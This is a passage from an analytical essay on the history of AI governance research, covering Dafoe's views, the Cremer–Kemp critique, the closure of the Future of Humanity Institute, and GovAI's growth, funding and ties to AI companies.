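Dafoe's wider view leads him back, by the end of the chapter, to a conclusion close to Bostrom's. He recalls military analysts of the late 1920s who expected bombers carrying poison gas to transform war. Although they had the wrong weapon, they correctly anticipated the strategic logic of the nuclear age. He suggests that the scientists who warned after 1945 that the choice was "One World or None" may also have been right too early, because powerful technology and great-power competition may be "ultimately not compatible" with humanity's long-run flourishing. Strong global institutions may therefore be necessary, but he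 warns that they could also lead to global totalitarianism.

### Is the field too broad?

Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI is by far the greatest danger has good reason to worry about the Metropolis. A footnote in the 2020 essay cites Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 and from all causes at 1 in 6. On those figures, unaligned AI accounts for

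(1/10) ÷ (1/6) = 60%

of the total. A talented researcher who spends years on labour markets or social media is not working on that 60% directly.

Dafoe concedes that breadth makes it harder to set priorities, because people can no longer ignore most topics, but he replies that the field needs a varied portfolio because nobody knows which dynamics will matter most. That is a good argument for some breadth, but a funder can't use it to decide how much. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from LawAI, later found that people inside and outside the field were unclear about its different research programmes.

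The same disagreement often appears as a dispute between "near-term" research, on harms such as biased algorithms, and "long-term" research on extreme risks. Dafoe had worked on both for some time, and slides of his that the Future of Life Institute published in 2019 list privacy and fairness alongside safety and alignment. In the handbook chapter, he calls it unhelpful, and often mistaken, to treat the two as opposed. He recommends "scalable governance", meaning work on current problems that will also help with extreme ones.

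His discussion of criminal justice shows how this might work. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that an algorithm for predicting crime wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Researchers later proved that if two groups have different true crime rates, an imperfect algorithm cannot treat them equally on every common measure of accuracy, so society has to choose which kind of equality matters. People who want a far more powerful AI to follow human values would likewise have to agree on what those values require. It is less clear that work on fairness would help stop an AI that resisted control.

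### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Other critics thought the field was still too narrow. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the study of existential risk for relying on what they called the "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines the hope that technology will create enormous numbers of happy future beings with the belief that protecting this future is an overwhelming duty. They argued that few people hold such views, so researchers should not build them into the definition of catastrophe. Cremer was at FHI, and Kemp had co-written the paper on centralisation with two GovAI researchers.

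They called the field elitist. Its main centres were in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money came from billionaires. FHI alone had received over $14 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. They worried most about emergency measures. Governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency ends, and one study they cited found that natural disasters killed more people where executives used more of these powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. They thought an aspiring autocrat could easily use Bostrom's ideas about universal surveillance.

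Cremer and Kemp mainly criticised Bostrom and Ord, but some of their criticism also applies to Dafoe's programme. They doubted that the 2016 survey of AI researchers, which Ord had relied on for his estimate, could show whether AI was an existential risk. They also questioned "military-economic adaptationism", a theory from Dafoe's earlier work under which competition ensures that somebody will build any technology that offers a large strategic advantage. They argued that states can give up such technologies. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 convention banned hostile uses of weather modification and seems to have curtailed research. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the theory because nobody had shown that controlling the weather could win a war.

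The two sides were closer on other points than the dispute suggests. Cremer and Kemp objected to ranking direct risks above indirect ones, but Dafoe had already written that a risk factor can matter as much as a more direct cause. Cremer and Kemp also drew some of their evidence that democracy makes war less likely from papers Dafoe co-wrote.

Cremer and Kemp's criticism applies more strongly to Dafoe's theory of impact. He wanted research to give prestige to people with thoughtful views on long-term risks, and to give experts access to the powerful. Cremer and Kemp thought it was unfair and unsafe for a homogeneous group of experts to influence decision-makers in this way. They wanted citizens' assemblies to examine risky policies and a wider public to approve them. The programme had surveyed Americans about AI, but the survey didn't let them vote on the researchers' recommendations.

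Cremer's *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021) reports that more than 20 people reviewed the paper and that some, often senior scholars, tried to stop its publication because they feared losing funding. Several funders replied publicly that such criticism would not count against anyone. Another reader found the paper poorly argued because it covered too much and often cited an objection without making the case for it. The reader also pointed out that it never discussed how a democratic process could represent future generations, who cannot vote. This is a real gap, though a small group of experts has no obvious right to speak for future generations either. Cremer and Kemp kept their main charge in a 2024 book version, which argues that the approach serves elites who contribute to the risk.

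### Which perspective has held up

Most commentators since 2025 have favoured a wide view, though many of them think the field has not adopted one. Casper (2025), in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, found it puzzling that safety researchers concentrate so much on alignment, since an AI that faithfully serves its operator can still do harm if the operator wants it to. A commenter replied that researchers already do plenty of other work, citing METR, which tests AI models and grew out of an alignment organisation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community that built its own intellectual world outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths, which sounds much more like Dafoe's Island than his Metropolis.

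People also disagree about what the field is for. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the idea that any project to reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, and find it in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work.

A wide view of AI risk is compatible with expecting fast progress. *Alignment is not all you need* assumes that human-level AI could arrive within a few years, and argues that people would still be in trouble if AI produced all the wealth, because they would have no leverage to make anyone treat them well. Dafoe raised the same worry in 2022. He argued that workers gained freedom and prosperity after the industrial revolution partly because machines made their labour more valuable, and that AI might end that.

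The general-purpose technology perspective probably best explains AI politics up to 2026, which has included disputes over chips, exports, antitrust law and the sharing of profits. The ecology perspective also fits, since several companies have models of similar strength and run agents in large groups. But AI does a growing share of AI research, so the superintelligence perspective may yet prove the most important, and no evidence so far rules that out.

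Dafoe, who later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, still gives competition a central role. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that when one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group.

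## How the research group formed, left Oxford and grew

Dafoe's research centre left Oxford in 2021 because the university told him he could not hold both his post there and his job at DeepMind. Three years later, Oxford closed FHI, where the centre had started. The departure and the closure had different causes, although they overlapped in time and involved many of the same people.

### FHI's early money and its turn to AI

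In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, which Ough describes as the largest gift the university had ever received. A small part of it paid for FHI, initially for three years. Bostrom had three salaried researchers, and they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as improving people's thinking. Sandberg recalls that money was tight and researchers sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills.

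Between 2005 and 2016, 60% of FHI's funding came from Martin's school at Oxford, 20% from private donors and 20% from the insurer Amlin. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers risked a shared disaster by all relying on the same risk models. FHI's work on AI grew after a conference in January 2011, where Bostrom circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*.

The first large grant for AI policy came in 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists $1.5 million for Bostrom to create a "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence". This was most of the $1.8 million that FHI researchers received in that round. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) describes the plan as a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre that would develop policies for governments and industry leaders to adopt.

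Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project provided the money, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015). The technical abstract in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) is about AI systems that exceed human capabilities in most areas. So the policy work, like Bostrom's book, began from the idea of superintelligence.

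That December an FHI staff member advertised four research posts, including one on AI strategy, in *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list. The Extropians were enthusiasts for radically improving human biology, and Bostrom had joined them in the 1990s. FHI may well have advertised elsewhere, but the message fits Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the field drew on a narrow circle of people.

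### From a Yale group to an Oxford centre

Dafoe started the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale in 2016. The following year he moved to Oxford and set up the Governance of AI Program, which became FHI's largest team. In 2018 it had five full-time researchers and was renamed the "Center for the Governance of AI" (GovAI), partly, Dafoe wrote, to signal its growth. GovAI gives 2018 as its founding year, but its current director, Ben Garfinkel, who was a founding member of the Yale group, counts from 2016 and wrote in 2026 that GovAI was ten years old.

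Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Dafoe's centre also received $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute and worked with Baobao Zhang on a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund. The Leverhulme Trust and the European Research Council also supported the centre.

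### How empirical the research was

Much of the research Dafoe proposed in his agenda was measurement, and the centre's annual reports show how much of it his researchers did. Dafoe listed nine pieces of research for 2018, not counting a syllabus. GovAI's annual reports add ten for 2019 and eleven for 2020. The table sorts these 30 works by their main method. Each work appears once, in the year the centre first listed it. The table excludes opinion articles, talks, and papers that the centre listed separately as the work of outside affiliates.

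| Main method | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Historical or country study | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Formal model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Legal or policy design | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Conceptual argument | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| All works | 9 | 10 | 11 | 30 |

A third of the research was empirical, if "empirical" means surveys and studies of history or particular countries. Even this overstates the share, because the three survey-based papers from 2020 are about war and coercion between states. One combines survey experiments with data on past conflicts to argue that giving women the vote makes democracies more peaceful. Without those three papers, 7 of 27 works are empirical.

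Some of the sorting is debatable. A paper on who owns AI examines what companies and governments do with patents and other intellectual property, but it is mostly legal analysis. Two other policy papers describe existing practice, one on technical standards and one on a conference's rule that authors discuss the social effects of their research. Counting all three as empirical would raise the total to 13 of 30, still less than half.

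The clearest change is the decline of purely conceptual work, from six of nine pieces in 2018 to three of eleven in 2020. Policy design grew more than measurement did. The count leaves out projects that took years to finish, such as the 2019 survey of AI researchers and the study of the Baruch Plan, both published in 2021. It also gives a survey of 2,000 Americans the same weight as a short conference paper.

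In the one historical study from 2020, Cullen O'Keefe examined how national security concerns had affected past American antitrust decisions, and noted that cooperation between AI companies on safety might raise antitrust questions. Six years later, that was a central issue in the dispute over a joint slowdown.

### Why GovAI left the university

In 2021 DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior role. According to *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the university said that he could not hold a dual appointment, and that GovAI could not remain an Oxford research centre unless he did. The announcement does not give the university's reasons. GovAI decided to become an independent nonprofit and later relaunched as one.

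GovAI had already been considering becoming a nonprofit, partly because it would mean much less administration. Most of the people in its network also worked outside Oxford by then, at other universities, companies and think tanks. Sandberg says simply that GovAI left to escape the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy. The two accounts are compatible. Dafoe's new job prompted the change, and the faculty's rules seem to have been a reason to welcome it.

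The separation was gradual. GovAI stayed in the same building as FHI, and Garfinkel became GovAI's acting director while still leading FHI's own AI governance team. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, at first gave GovAI a legal home as its fiscal sponsor. GovAI became fully independent only in 2024, when it left a later sponsor, Effective Ventures, and set up its own American and British organisations. An advisory board then became a formal board of directors.

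The group's research stayed much the same at first, but it planned to do more to build the field. It ran two rounds of fellowships a year for junior researchers, and announced a conference and student prizes. It also said it might try making grants.

A commenter on the announcement objected to the plan for Dafoe to remain as co-leader. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and regulation of AI could affect Alphabet's share price. The commenter asked how a group co-led by a DeepMind employee could study such regulation without a severe conflict of interest. The commenter later withdrew a claim that Alphabet must try to maximise its share price, but stood by the rest of the objection.

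A GovAI representative replied that the issue was important and that the rules were not settled. People with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decision, for instance if GovAI ranked AI companies by how responsible they were. Most collaborators would have other employers, and GovAI would not manage them closely. GovAI also wanted a board on which no single sector, whether industry, policy or academia, had a majority.

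By the relaunch, Dafoe had a smaller role than the one first announced. As president, he advised the organisation while Garfinkel ran it. GovAI published its principles on conflicts of interest. One commenter welcomed the openness about funding but wanted a rule against taking money from certain companies in future, because even the possibility of receiving it could influence research.

### The closure of FHI

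FHI's own trouble with the university began before GovAI left. FHI's closing statement says that the philosophy faculty froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Much of the £13.3 million grant was still unspent, so money was not the problem. Sandberg blames the freeze and the faculty's limited capacity to process new appointments.

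FHI staff say the faculty could not keep up with them. They joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had once taken to get a small approved grant into FHI's account. During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at FHI and was offered funding to extend it to the whole world. He told Ough that the expansion never happened because the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept.

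Others thought FHI had brought some of this on itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once worked there and is now on GovAI's board, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". For example, its staff travelled without risk assessments and once left the faculty paying the monthly charges on a visitor's forgotten SIM card. At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy asked the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, which staff said was badly received.

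In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up a training programme at FHI, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership and criticised his management. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom thought this had set FHI back by about a year. Sandberg, who worked at FHI almost from the start, admits that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics".

Oxford has said very little about the closure. In *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, a university spokesperson calls it a "difficult decision", says FHI made an important contribution and thanks its researchers. The university also expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue working in the field. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with the same statement, and the faculty's chair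 declined to comment. The account that the faculty caused a successful institute to close therefore comes almost entirely from one side.

The Cherwell article also describes controversies around FHI, including a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996 and apologised for in early 2023. The controversy over the email cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years before the apology. It may have made the faculty less willing to renew contracts, but nobody has said so on the record.

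GovAI probably saved much of the governance research by leaving FHI in 2021. Had it stayed, it could not have hired anyone under the freeze, and its members would have lost their posts by 2024.

### GovAI in 2025 and 2026

GovAI has grown quickly since then, especially after 2023.

| Year | Team | Fellows | Applications for fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 core researchers | 5 | Over 250 |
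| 2020 | 9 core researchers | 7 | About 140 |
| 2023 | About 20 full-time staff | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | 30 full-time staff | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | 40 full-time staff | 81 | 18,000 |

The figure of 140 follows from the 5% acceptance rate that GovAI reported for 2020. The number of fellows in 2025 is uncertain because GovAI's annual report (2026) gives 74 in one place and 81 in another. Either way, fewer than one applicant in 200 got a place.

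GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before. About 60% went on staff, and some of the rest paid for fitting out an office in central London, where GovAI moved from Oxford in April. Its main named funders were Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Garfinkel is executive director, and Markus Anderljung directs policy and research. The board includes Jeffrey Ding and Toby Ord. For 2026, GovAI planned to open an office in Washington, take on about 100 fellows and expand its research team by 25 to 50%.

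The research has become more practical and quantitative. In a randomised trial, GovAI researchers and others tested AI tools on legal work and found productivity gains of 34 to 140% on most tasks. Another project found that a large data centre costs a similar amount in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, which suggests that American companies have reasons other than cost for building in the Gulf.

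A 2025 report by Luca Righetti shows how far the approach has moved from Bostrom's urn of inventions. Righetti estimated the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, and how AI might change it. He supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The chance would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, which he equates with 12,000 extra deaths a year on average. This implies about 1.4 million deaths in each epidemic, since

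12,000 ÷ (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave similar middle estimates, though all of them were very uncertain. Estimates like these can't establish whether the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, but a government can use them to compare the danger with the cost of a particular safeguard, which it can't do with Bostrom's urn metaphor.

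By mid-2026, GovAI had also published work on autonomous drones and on an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months. A survey of 185 officials found that most government workers used AI daily for routine tasks.

### Influence on governments and companies

GovAI's researchers now help to write official documents. Garfinkel and Sam Manning were among the writers of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert assessment of the risks of advanced AI. Anderljung was a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act. Other staff have worked temporarily in the British government and at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, thanks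 Robert Trager, who leads GovAI's work on international governance and co-directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford.

Much of GovAI's advice to companies concerns safety frameworks, documents in which a developer says what level of danger would be unacceptable and how it will keep its AI below that level. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says its researchers gave some companies feedback on their frameworks. In November 2024, GovAI and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a conference on the subject for about 100 people from companies, universities and civil society.

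This evidence of access comes mostly from GovAI itself. The annual reports do not identify a sentence in the code or a threshold in a company's framework that would have been different without GovAI. Its influence through people is easier to trace, and fits Dafoe's view that most of the value of research comes from something other than the written answer. Jade Leung, for example, managed projects at GovAI and wrote her thesis there on who controls new technologies. By November 2025 she was the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. About 60% of GovAI's fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish.

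### Has closeness to AI companies shaped the research?

GovAI had links with AI companies before Dafoe moved to DeepMind. OpenAI helped to fund the Windfall Clause report, and six of the 17 reports and academic papers that GovAI listed for 2020 had a co-author at OpenAI or DeepMind. Dafoe sat on GovAI's board while working at DeepMind, until the formal board took over in 2024. Former fellows have gone to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

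GovAI's research subjects have also changed in a way that suits these relationships. GovAI's *About us*, from early 2019, described the centre's focus as the political challenges of AI that might matter as much as the industrial revolution. Today the first of the four main questions on GovAI's website is how developers of general-purpose AI can make responsible decisions. There is much less about who should hold power in a world with superintelligence, or whether an international body should develop it.

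Governments seem to have had a similar effect. GovAI's recent American research covers export promotion, the cost of data centres and how the Department of Labor could carry out its part of the administration's AI plan. Where Dafoe listed four catastrophes, Garfinkel now asks how decision-makers can ensure that valuable AI is "developed quickly and adopted widely", as well as how to protect the public.

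A centre with no ties to industry might also have taken up these subjects, since they only emerged after 2018. In that year companies had no safety frameworks to study and the EU had no AI law to interpret. GovAI says it changes its priorities as AI develops and new opportunities arise. But those opportunities often come from people who want advice, and these people are more likely to ask how to run a safety framework than whether they should have so much power.

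There is less evidence that the links have softened GovAI's conclusions. Its researchers have argued for government supervision of leading developers and proposed ways for outsiders to check whether companies follow their safety frameworks. They have also criticised policies that let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a similar AI model. In terms of the 2013 race model, such a policy lets one careless team lower safety for everyone.

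GovAI's defence in 2021 was weaker than this record. Its representative said that the centre's policy work had been cautious, and had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation or praised particular companies. A critic could reply that a group worried about offending companies would behave the same way. A public ranking of companies would be a better test. GovAI researchers designed a rubric for grading safety frameworks in 2024, but the 2025 list of publications contains no grades.

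GovAI's formal protections are better than they were. None of the five directors or the funders named in the 2025 report works for a leading AI company. At least three directors work at universities or university institutes, so GovAI has missed its aim of avoiding an academic majority, though such a majority does little to increase industry's influence. GovAI also received money from several anonymous donors in 2024, which is a more serious gap because outsiders cannot check all of its funding for conflicts.

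GovAI may be returning to some of the larger political questions. It planned to study how states, including their armed forces, use AI, and what happens when AI automates AI research. It has started this research, with work on drones and the intelligence explosion.
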